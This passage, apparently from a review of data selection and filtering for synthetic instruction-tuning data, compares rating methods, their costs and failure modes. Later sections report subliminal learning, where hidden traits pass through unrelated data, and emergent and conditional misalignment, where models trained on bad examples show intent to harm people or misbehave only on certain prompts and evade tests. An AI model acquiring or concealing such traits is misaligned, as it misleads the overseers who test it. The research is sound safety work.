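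RDS+ outperformed balanced random selection at every size from 10,000 to 2.5 million examples. Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, or 6% of the pool, worked about as well as training on the full pool, and training on more than a million worked better. On the Tülu 3 pool, a student based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.1 with 939,000 selected examples, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection.

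More than half of the 3.4-point lead at 326,000 training examples comes from GSM8K, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2. The results also depend on the choice of samples. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the samples from the seven tests with questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Tülu 2 student still scored 50.4. The same substitution on the Tülu 3 pool gave 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection. RDS+ therefore works best when the developer knows which tasks the student will do and has representative examples of them.

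### Why an advantage can disappear at scale

As rating-based selection takes a larger share of the pool, it runs out of top-rated examples and overlaps more with random selection. If a method selects a share *f* of the pool, a random sample of the same size contains, on average, the same share *f* of the selected examples. The overlap is 5% when choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000, but 43% when choosing 2.5 million from 5.8 million. Any advantage must disappear as *f* approaches 1, because the two sets become identical. Ties can make the ratings useless for choosing between examples well before that point. With the original AlpaGasus ratings, a developer who wanted 20,000 of Alpaca's examples would have to take more than half of those 20,000 from the roughly 30,000 tied at 4.0.

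A rating-based method can lose its advantage over random selection when good examples run out, but it does worse than random selection only if its scoring favors something that harms the set, such as a lack of variety. In a small pool from one source, even a narrow selection may cover most of the relevant skills. In a mixed pool, the highest-scoring examples may come from a few sources and leave out whole skills. With 326,000 examples, the IFD student had the best AlpacaEval score apart from one RDS+ student (57.4), but it scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, where balanced random selection gave 87.9.

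Xia and colleagues tested whether lost variety explains the poor results by grouping similar OpenHermes examples and taking the best-scoring ones from each group. With cross-entropy scores, grouping improved the Qwen2 student by 3.2 points and the Llama 3 student by 4.9. With SelectIT, the rating method, it changed the average by at most about 0.2 points. Lost variety therefore explains the poor results of cross-entropy much better than those of SelectIT.

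Many scores also depend on length. On OpenHermes, selecting by IFD picked instructions that averaged 42 tokens, while selecting by cross-entropy tended to pick long answers, even to simple questions. A larger pool can make such a bias worse. The top 10,000 examples are 5% of a pool of 200,000 but only 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million, so their scores are more extreme and more likely to reflect peculiarities of the text. This may be why students trained on highest-loss or IFD-selected examples did worse when the pool grew but the number of selected examples stayed the same.

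Selecting examples by length can also help. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and selected by length within each group. Compared with its average under random selection, Llama 3 scored 3.2 points higher when trained on examples from OpenHermes and 2.2 points higher with examples from WildChat. Qwen2 showed no clear improvement.

### Positive results from 2025 and 2026

A method that combines ratings with variety did better. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) selected from 707,000 examples in eight datasets, most of which have model-written answers. A classifier sorts the examples into seven categories, and the quality rater depends on the category. For mathematics, a reward model scores every step of a solution, and the lowest step score becomes the solution's score. For code, a language model judges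 whether the program is correct and writes an improved version. The score is based on the share of lines left unchanged, and it is halved if the original was wrong. A ten-line program with two changed lines scores 0.8 if it was correct and 0.4 if it was not.

Another model predicts each example's difficulty, based on how often 18 language models failed on similar material. The method multiplies quality by difficulty, groups similar examples within each category and takes the highest-scoring examples from each group. It also fixes each category's share of the final set.

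Mirza and colleagues compared their method with random samples of the same size. With 100,000 examples, it had the highest average across five base models and 13 benchmarks, ahead of random selection, DEITA and the full pool. With Mistral 7B, it also led at sizes from 1,000 to 50,000. But it only tied with random selection on MT-Bench, and no method had a clear advantage when 96% of the pool came from two categories. A random sample with the same category shares would show how much of the gain comes from the ratings.

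In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) rate each example by how much it helps a model when included in the prompt. Iskander and colleagues used a similar method with seven fixed tasks, but Han and Huang test each example on varied, difficult questions related to it. The score is the average drop in IFD on those questions, with more weight on the less similar ones. They then add high-scoring examples to the training set, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

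Student models trained on the selected 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM, two sets of model-written examples, won more comparisons than they lost against models trained on all the data. However, the main experiments have no random baseline. The only random baseline is in a medical test, where student models trained on 30% of MedQuAD, a set of health questions and answers. The table gives average accuracy on three medical benchmarks.

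| Student | Random 30% | Selected 30% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.8% |

The margins over random selection, 14.5 and 6.8 points, are far larger than in the other comparisons and may be partly due to a weak baseline. On the medical part of MMLU, Llama scored 71.3% after training on the full set and 45.7% after training on the random sample. A random 30% has nearly the same mix of examples as the full set, so a drop of 26 points is surprising. Training on several random samples would show whether this one was unusual.

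Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, use estimated influence to improve the generator's instructions instead of filtering its output. A model writes a rubric for each source document, and a generator follows the rubric to write a question-answer pair. The rubric writer then receives a reward based on the pair's estimated influence on the student:

influence = Σ *ηᵢ* cos(*gᵢ*, *uᵢ*), summed over checkpoints *i* of the student.

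Here *ηᵢ* is the learning rate, *gᵢ* is the gradient of the student's loss on a validation question, and *uᵢ* is the gradient for the new pair, adjusted for the training algorithm. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the pair should reduce the loss on the validation question.

The resulting student models did better on many benchmarks than those trained on other public datasets, but those datasets range from 2,500 to a million examples, compared with about 26,000 here. The main comparison therefore lacks a random baseline of the same size. The medical experiment used the official MedQA test questions to calculate influence and then reported accuracy on MedQA, so that score is not an independent test.

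In a smaller experiment that is more informative about selection, the team trained student models on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs. The subsets' influence scores explained 57% and 54% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. Influence scores can therefore help predict which of two sets of the same size will give higher accuracy, but the experiment did not compare a set selected for high influence with a random one.

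The choice of validation questions probably matters as much here as it does for RDS+. LESS, which uses the same kind of estimate, beat balanced random selection by 2 points when Ivison and colleagues gave it samples from each target test. But it did worse than random selection in three of four settings when Xia and colleagues used random examples from the pool as its validation set.

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test that compares judge-filtered training sets with random samples of the same size. GPT-4o mini wrote 10,000 instructions with answers, revised the answers, and then judged the two versions, preferring the revised answer in about 5,000 cases. A student model trained on 4,000 of these won 42.64% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length, and one trained on all 10,000 won 43.96%. Students trained on random subsets scored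 lower than those trained on judge-filtered ones, but no filtered set beat the full set. The 1.3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about 1.7 points reported for the full-data student's uncorrected win rate, so the filtered and full sets may be equally good.

### The cost of rating a pool

A filter has to score the whole pool, however few examples it keeps. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost in dollars at 2024 prices.

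| Pool | AlpaGasus ratings | DEITA scores | Cherry scores | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol | $50.00 | $130.00 | $427.00 | $216.00 |

If training cost is proportional to the number of examples, training on 10,000 selected Alpaca examples adds $3.00. This brings the total for AlpaGasus to $15.66, slightly more than training on the full set. On Evol, rating and then training on 10,000 examples would cost about $61, compared with $216 for the full set.

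How much compute rating takes relative to training depends mainly on the sizes of the rater and the student. By a common estimate, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations to read a token and 6*N* to train on it, so two training passes take about 12*N* operations per token. If the rater is as large as the student, reading the pool once takes a sixth as much compute as training on all of it for two passes. A rater with more than six times as many parameters as the student uses more compute than that training, even without counting the compute for processing instructions and generating explanations of scores.

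By the same estimate, scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much computation as training on about 970,000. That is 97 times the computation needed to train on 10,000 selected examples, but only 39% of the computation needed to train on 2.5 million. Ivison and colleagues, whose formula assigns twice as much computation to scoring, found that RDS+ beat random selection at equal computation only when about 326,000 or more examples were selected.

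Their measured times are more favorable to selection. RDS+ took 87 GPU-hours to process the 4.8 million examples in the Tülu 3 pool, while training on 2.5 million examples took 496 GPU-hours. At that rate, selecting 939,000 examples and training on them would take about 270 GPU-hours, compared with 950 for training on the entire pool. Scoring with a smaller model can take even less compute. In a test on 100,000 examples, selection with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 61.9 across eight students, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B and 62.5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

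Other methods are impractical for large pools. ZIP took about a week to select 50,000 examples. Xia and colleagues abandoned NUGGETS, an earlier method that tests each example in a prompt, because it would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

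## Faults that ratings miss and harms that accuracy does not show

Nearly all the experiments so far measure a filter's effect by the student's test accuracy, and most of the ratings are based on one finished example at a time. But an example can look sound and still be bad training data because of how the generator wrote it. A student can also score well on a test while its reasoning gets worse, or while it misbehaves on topics outside the test.

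### Correct traces written with the answer in view

When a generator can't solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the known answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting trace passes a correctness filter because it ends with the answer the generator was given. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does to distillation in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*.

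Qwen3-8B generated traces for 935 mathematics problems twice, once with the answer hidden and once with it shown. Researchers kept only the traces that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
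| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Training on traces written with the answer hidden left that score unchanged, while training on traces written with the answer in view lowered it substantially. The answer-in-view traces were shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap, because the model still scored 95.0% when the team cut the hidden-answer traces to the same length.

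The damage is easier to overlook in a weaker model, because its accuracy can still rise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on traces written with the answer visible, but it reached 89.7% with traces written with the answer hidden.

A possible cause is that traces written with the answer in view often state it early. 47% of them did so within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of traces written with the answer hidden. An early-answer trace justifies a known result instead of searching for an unknown one, which is no use to a student that has to find the answer itself during a test. Training only on the 438 early-answer traces gave 64.2% on MATH-500, while training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 traces, typically 1.4% of the text, raised their score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

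Telling the model to reason towards the answer did more harm than showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. Two prompts with more neutral wording gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

Filtering out traces that state the answer early would only partly fix the problem. A student trained on the 497 remaining traces still scored 8.6 points lower than one trained on hidden-answer traces for the same problems. The filter would also reject harmless examples. Among the hidden-answer traces for the other 438 problems, 49% also stated the answer early, yet a student trained on that set scored 94.0%.

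In the study by Yu and colleagues, student models trained on traces with wrong answers scored only about a point lower on average. The models and tests differ between the studies, but the contrast suggests that how a trace reaches its answer can matter more than whether the answer is right.

In practice, developers usually show the answer only for problems that the generator failed to solve. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding such traces to the hidden-answer ones. When the added traces made up 46% of the set, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 4.0 points in a single run. The loss depends on the task. Showing the reference solution when generating code traces lowered the student's pass rate on a programming test by 9.5 points, but the students trained on mathematics showed no clear loss on multiple-choice tests.

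### Phrases that reveal the hidden diagnosis

Some traces mention the answer that the generator was given. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), a generator with 8 billion parameters received 18,388 case reports with the correct diagnoses and wrote reasoning for each. Some traces contained remarks such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy." A student with 1.5 billion parameters learned the same phrase and used it in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although it no longer had access to the diagnosis. Of those remarks, 89.1% named the wrong disease.

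Deleting the phrase from the training traces, and changing nothing else, raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The reported figures imply a net gain of about 47 correct diagnoses. The new student got 48 more cases right where the first student had named a wrong disease in the phrase and 19 more where the phrase had not appeared, but 20 fewer where the phrase had named the right disease. Because the cases are grouped by what the first student wrote, selection alone would produce some of these gains and losses.

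The improvement is statistically significant across test cases, but each student comes from one training run. The study also has no student trained on traces written without the diagnosis, so it can't show how much of the damage the deletion repaired. Both students were weak, and a keyword search that copied the diagnosis of the most similar training case got 39% right.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

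*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checked the student's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 20,356 traces for multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, and the team trained Qwen3-8B only on traces with correct answers. When the team sampled 64 answers per question and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

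Kimi K2.6 judged the student's reasoning one step at a time, given the question and the correct option. It marked a step as wrong if any claim in it was false. The share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after. On the 784 questions that both the original and the trained model answered correctly in the audited trace, it rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A correctness filter would accept all the traces from these 784 questions as training data for another model.

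The rates depend on the judge and its instructions, but they increased by 7.7 to 19.8 points in every combination that Jiang and colleagues report. Two clinical experts independently labeled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found an increase of about 13 points.

A much smaller share of steps, 17.3%, was marked wrong in the generator's own reasoning on the test questions, so stricter step-by-step filtering of its traces might not have prevented the problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. Accuracy could still rise because the student was often already close to choosing the right option. For 123 of the 159 questions that majority voting newly got right, the correct option had already been the second most common answer.

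Traces written with the answer in view also contributed to the increase in wrong steps. They made up only 4.3% of the training data, but leaving them out reduced the average increase from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a sample of 500 questions.

The share of wrong steps did not rise in every case. Average increases were smaller for Qwen3 students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, at 3.9 and 5.2 points. Mistral 7B started with much lower accuracy, which rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, while its share of wrong steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. The share also did not rise on a school science test, where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer.

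### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A generator can also pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. The generator receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and continues sequences of numbers. A program keeps only outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. The student starts from the same base model and trains on these sequences without the hidden instruction. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

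The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In one experiment, Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a generator with a preference for cats. A student whose weights were all free to change named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, named the cat 87% of the time.

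Nief, Fu and colleagues based the title claim of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) on results like these. But Feng, Springer and colleagues later found strong transfer without LoRA when they used 500,000 different sequences. More data from the same generator strengthened the signal, so a developer can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute it.

Other limits on transfer are better supported. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and transfer in Qwen2.5 depended on the prompt. A student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a hidden instruction produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

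Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the generator and student to share a base model. Later studies, including the one by Feng, Springer and colleagues, found weak transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weakness to model-specific parts of the signal.

The effect also extends to ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on paraphrases from a model that preferred dolphins. Strict checks ensured that each paraphrase kept the meaning of its source. The student models' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

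In a related design called phantom transfer, the generator answers general instructions, and a judge given the hidden preference removes any answer that hints at it. The student still acquires the preference, even across different base models. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which judges and people could often identify. A better rater might therefore catch some of this transfer, but probably not transfer through numbers.

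### Traits passed on by the selection itself

The choice of examples can transmit a trait even if the generator has none. A method called logit-linear selection, which Feng, Springer and colleagues also tested, starts from an existing dataset in which each question *q* has a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*. A model scores each pair of answers with and without a hidden instruction *s*:

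*w* = [log p(*a* | *q*, *s*) − log p(*b* | *q*, *s*)] − [log p(*a* | *q*) − log p(*b* | *q*)].

The score *w* is high if the instruction makes the preferred answer *a* more probable relative to the rejected answer *b*. If the instruction raises the log probability of *a* by 0.5 and that of *b* by 0.1, then *w* = 0.4. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the preference in the instruction, even though the model that selected the pairs wrote none of the answers.

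*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar effect when a judge scored a student during reinforcement learning. The student picked up the judge's hidden trait from the scores alone, but judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer. In both experiments, the researchers planted the trait. The rater in an ordinary quality filter has no such instruction but may still have preferences of its own, and the risk of passing them to the student is probably greatest when the two share a base model.

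### Harmful answers and wider misbehavior

Training on one kind of bad answer can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o after training the model to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with deliberately wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong answers, which a rater is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

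Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how many bad examples cause a model to become misaligned. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were bad, but for code it appeared only when 75% were bad.

Those thresholds depend on how one tests the student. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual test questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. They also mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes, and compared answers to general questions with answers to versions about fishing or the sea.

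| Bad examples in the mix | Student | Usual questions | Questions resembling the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 20% | GPT-4o | at most 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, 90% | GPT-4o | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, 20% | GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, 90% | GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% on one question |

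Some misalignment remained under the coding instruction even when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code. The same dataset can therefore seem safe or unsafe, depending on the questions used to test the model.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong answers. Their charts for finance, health and law show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers are wrong. But their conclusion describes a dramatic drop in safety when 10% are wrong, so the study doesn't establish a reliable threshold.

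The number of bad examples matters less than what they are mixed with. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice and found a misalignment rate of about 45%. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, produced a similar rate. Wang and colleagues mixed about 300 bad examples with 5,700 good ones and saw no misalignment, though they used a different model.

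Some bad examples also do more harm than others, and a harmfulness rating doesn't fully capture the differences. Paulo and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate each example's influence on misaligned answers. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. If a filter catches only some of the harmful examples, its effect depends on which ones it misses.

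Most of these experiments used deliberately bad answers, as Kaur and colleagues did. The same share of ordinary mistakes may do less damage.

### Checks on the dataset and the student

Because accuracy tests can miss these harms, a useful filter can appear to have no benefit. After training on the mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o scored as well on TruthfulQA as it had before. On that test alone, a filter that removed every poisonous recipe would have appeared to make no difference. Accuracy can also make a pipeline look better than it is, as with Jiang and colleagues' pipeline, which raised accuracy but made the reasoning less reliable.

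Developers can detect some of these faults before training. They can record whether the generator saw the answer, which is often impossible to tell from a finished trace. Lee and colleagues also found that they could predict the loss of accuracy from a small sample of traces, by measuring how much more often a generator states the answer early when it has been shown the answer. Across eight models, this difference had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy. For a Llama-based model from NVIDIA, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. The test needs few resources, though eight models are a small sample.

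Subliminal signals require a check on the whole dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced a generator's number sequences with resampled ones that kept less of the original data, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. This suggests that much of the signal lies in how often certain numbers occur across the dataset, so no single sequence would look suspicious. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that finds such traits without knowing in advance what they are and prevents their transfer without lowering performance on the intended task. A simpler precaution is to test the generator for unwanted traits, or to choose one with a different base model from the student's.

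Other harms show up only in the trained student, so its reasoning needs a separate audit. The audit can be fairly small if the harm is large. With 150 steps from each model, as in the clinicians' review, an increase from 23% to 36% is about 2.5 standard errors. Detecting a 5-point increase with the same confidence would take roughly seven times as many steps.

In tests for misbehavior, the choice of questions matters more than the number of answers. If a student model gives 800 answers and none is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers on those questions is probably below 3/800, or about 0.4%. But that bound does not apply to questions that resemble the bad training examples, so a developer should write some with the same subject and format as those examples.

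Internal measurements may give an earlier warning than behavioral tests. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable features, and found a feature associated with toxic characters. This feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioral tests still found no misalignment.

Further training on good examples can hide misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 harmless conversations. A developer who repairs a student this way should repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the original bad data.

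## What published training pipelines do with ratings

Developers building a particular model mainly need it to work, and they can keep a filter without measuring its effect. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 show which filters they considered worth using, but only a few show whether the filter made the student model more accurate.

Four of these pipelines use language models as judges. *FineInstructions* turns web documents into about a billion question-answer pairs and keeps those that a small judge rates at least 4 out of 5. Bashir and colleagues keep the German law pairs that GPT-4 marks "yes". KDoS, the system in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, writes questions about facts from Wikipedia and keeps those that two judges score at least 8 out of 12 on average. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (Lin, Patel and Constantinides, 2025) generates multiple-choice questions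 about faults in industrial machines. A judge grades the answers on five levels from "very poor" to "excellent", and the pipeline discards those in the lowest two levels.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a small model that evaluates other models' answers, describes filtering with a reward model. Reports on general-purpose models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mostly describe filtering with rules and correctness checks.

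| Pipeline | Rater | Scale and threshold | Share kept | Test of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FineInstructions* | Flow Judge, 3.8 billion parameters | At least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Not reported | With and without, mixed results |
| Bashir and colleagues | GPT-4 with the statute | Yes or no | 75% | None |
| *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* | DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 | Three yes/no tests, then at least 8 of 12 | Unclear | With and without, gain of 1.1 points |
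| Lin and colleagues | Language model | At least "average" on five grades | Not reported (about 6,200 per set) | None |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Reward model ArmoRM | Differs by dataset | Not reported | Against random samples, gains on some datasets |
| *Olmo 3* | Code tests, constraint checkers, rules | Pass or fail | Not reported (2.27 million kept) | Informal, for one filter |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, visual tasks | Known answers, with a judge for free-form ones | Match, with confidence of at least 0.90 | Not reported (14,169 kept) | Only the new data against no such data |

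The retention rate of KDoS is unclear. In one run, 834,624 of 2,161,357 new pairs had quality defects, so the filter kept 61% if it rejected exactly those. But the run added 0.27 billion tokens, which is about what 2.16 million pairs of average length contain. The 2,161,357 pairs may therefore be only those that had already passed the filter.

### Comparisons with and without the filter

*FineInstructions* trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on judged and unjudged pairs. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison resembles one with a random sample of the same size. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on judged pairs won 46.5% of comparisons against the model trained on unjudged pairs with the smaller source corpus, and 61.4% with the larger one. On MixEval, which has reference answers, judging raised accuracy slightly with the smaller corpus and lowered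 it slightly with the larger. The paper concludes that judging helps overall, especially on AlpacaEval, but that conclusion depends mostly on the larger corpus.

The results for KDoS are more consistent. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks with the quality filter, by between 0.8 and 2.8 points. A student model with 4 billion parameters answered 22.8% of 32,257 factual questions correctly with the filter and 21.7% without it. KDoS keeps generating until it reaches a target number of tokens, so a stricter filter requires more generation but avoids the main drawback of filtering a fixed pool, a smaller training set.

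The same study compares simpler ways of choosing synthetic pairs. Random selection gave 18.3% accuracy, and selection by judge ratings gave 20.6%. Taking equal shares from each subject area gave 20.9%, so balancing the subjects helped about as much as rating the pairs.

### Two pipelines without that comparison

Bashir and colleagues credit careful generation and filtering for their student models' gains. As a minimal baseline, they left the question-answer pairs from a simpler prompt unreviewed. Training on those pairs lowered Llama's accuracy on open questions about legal documents from 43.0% to 35.4%, while training on the filtered pairs instead raised it to 55.4%. They take the drop as a sign that synthetic data can do harm without quality control. But the two sets came from different prompts, so the filter may not explain the difference.

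Lin and colleagues apply two filters. Three models first vote on the answer to each question, and the pipeline keeps a reasoning trace only if it reaches the winning answer. The judge then assigns its five grades to the remaining traces. The team did not test the judge, but it tested how much correct answers matter by pairing the traces with wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on 2,667 questions derived from industrial standards.

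| Student | Before fine-tuning | Winning answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% | 51.1% | 37.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 38.1% | 14.3% |

All three students scored lower after training on wrong answers than they had before. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between training on correct and incorrect traces in mathematics, so this result supports the idea that wrong answers do more damage when the test is about facts. The case is extreme, however, because the answers were deliberately wrong and contradicted the reasoning printed above them, which ordinary errors often don't do. The experiment supports checking the answers but doesn't show whether the judge's grades are useful.

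Both teams had enough computing power for the missing comparison. Fine-tuning a student took Bashir and colleagues 9 to 10 hours on one GPU, and it took Lin and colleagues less than an hour on two. *FineInstructions* and KDoS include the comparison even though their training required far more computation.

### Rules and checks in reports on larger models

*Olmo 3* assembled 2.27 million examples with reasoning traces. A model wrote up to 16 answers to each programming question, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, programs checked that answers met each constraint. Further rules removed unfinished traces, heavy repetition and mentions of other AI developers.

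The Olmo team filtered mathematics more lightly. A third of all the examples are mathematics traces from the OpenThoughts project, which had decided to drop verification. The team regenerated the unfinished traces and discarded any that remained unfinished, but describes no check of the final answers in this part of the data.

The team's trial training runs compared sources of data. Adding examples from a collection of verified solutions raised the average on nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 47.3, the largest gain from any source. Replacing the programming examples in the base mix with the team's own test-filtered Python answers lowered the average to 36.9. In both cases the questions changed along with the filter, so neither result isolates the effect of verification.

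NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a project that trained on more than 18 million examples and applied a single filter to all subjects. The filter removes malformed examples, such as those that call a tool they never define. It also removes traces that repeat the same word sequences, which the team found to be a strong sign of poor reasoning, and traces with nationalistic phrases such as "our nation". Such rules take almost no computation per example, whereas a judge would have to read every trace. They also target faults of form, which did disproportionate harm in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments.

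For its newer models, NVIDIA removed every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens to focus on well-developed, multi-step reasoning. This rule would have discarded most of Yu and colleagues' main traces, which were much shorter on average. It probably also removes many easy problems, whereas a correctness filter tends to remove hard ones.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also describes a strict filter for demonstrations in which a model uses tools to examine images and video. Each demonstration had to run without errors and end in the known answer. For free-form answers, the model that had produced the answer judged whether it matched, and the team required a stated confidence of at least 0.90. Training on the 14,169 surviving demonstrations raised the average on a set of visual benchmarks from 50.5 to 54.8. The baseline had no training of this kind, so the gain reflects the combined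 effect of the data and the filter.

Not all pipelines check responses for correctness, even where they can. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which covers models that work through a command line, treats correctness checks as an option to try. Its standard filters remove responses that contain Chinese characters or reveal which model wrote them.

A correctness check can also remove whole topics. *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs* (2025) kept a generated caption for a medical image only if its diagnosis matched the known one. So few chest X-ray captions passed for five of the 15 diagnoses that the developers dropped those diagnoses, which left the student with no chest X-ray examples of them.

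Some pipelines use bad answers in training. The Olmo team found that further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made its model worse. It then paired those traces with answers from a weaker source and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair, which improved it. For this kind of training, the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either, so ratings can be used to build pairs instead of to choose what to delete.

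### How developers choose a threshold

A histogram of the scores shows how many examples each threshold would keep, but not where the bad examples begin. It also helps a developer avoid placing the threshold where scores are so crowded that a tiny change would remove half the data. In Chen and colleagues' ratings of Alpaca, scores spike at 4.0, so a developer has to keep either most of the data or less than a fifth.

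Many thresholds follow convention. Lin and colleagues took their criteria from Magpie, an earlier method for generating instructions, and call their thresholds empirical. *FineInstructions* gives no reason for choosing 4 out of 5. A conventional threshold is easy to defend when the grades have names, since few developers want to train on answers graded "poor", but a threshold that suits one judge works badly with a stricter or more lenient one.

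Developers make other decisions by reading the text themselves. The *FineInstructions* team set a different threshold by hand, requiring a similarity of 0.865 to match a document with a question template. It attributes such choices partly to a limited computing budget. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), developers noticed that models were inventing dates for the end of their training data, linked this to synthetic instructions that mentioned such dates, and removed those instructions. The *Olmo 3* team wrote its own questions for a "vibe test" and judged from the answers that removing irrelevant topics, such as requests for images, improved the model.

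Reading gives more guidance if the reader counts the bad examples. Suppose that a share *e* of the pairs in a set are bad. By the exchange rate for randomly flipped labels, adding a small number *n* of further pairs, of which a share *x* are bad, changes the value of the set by about

*n*(1 − 2*e*)(1 + 2*e* − 4*x*).

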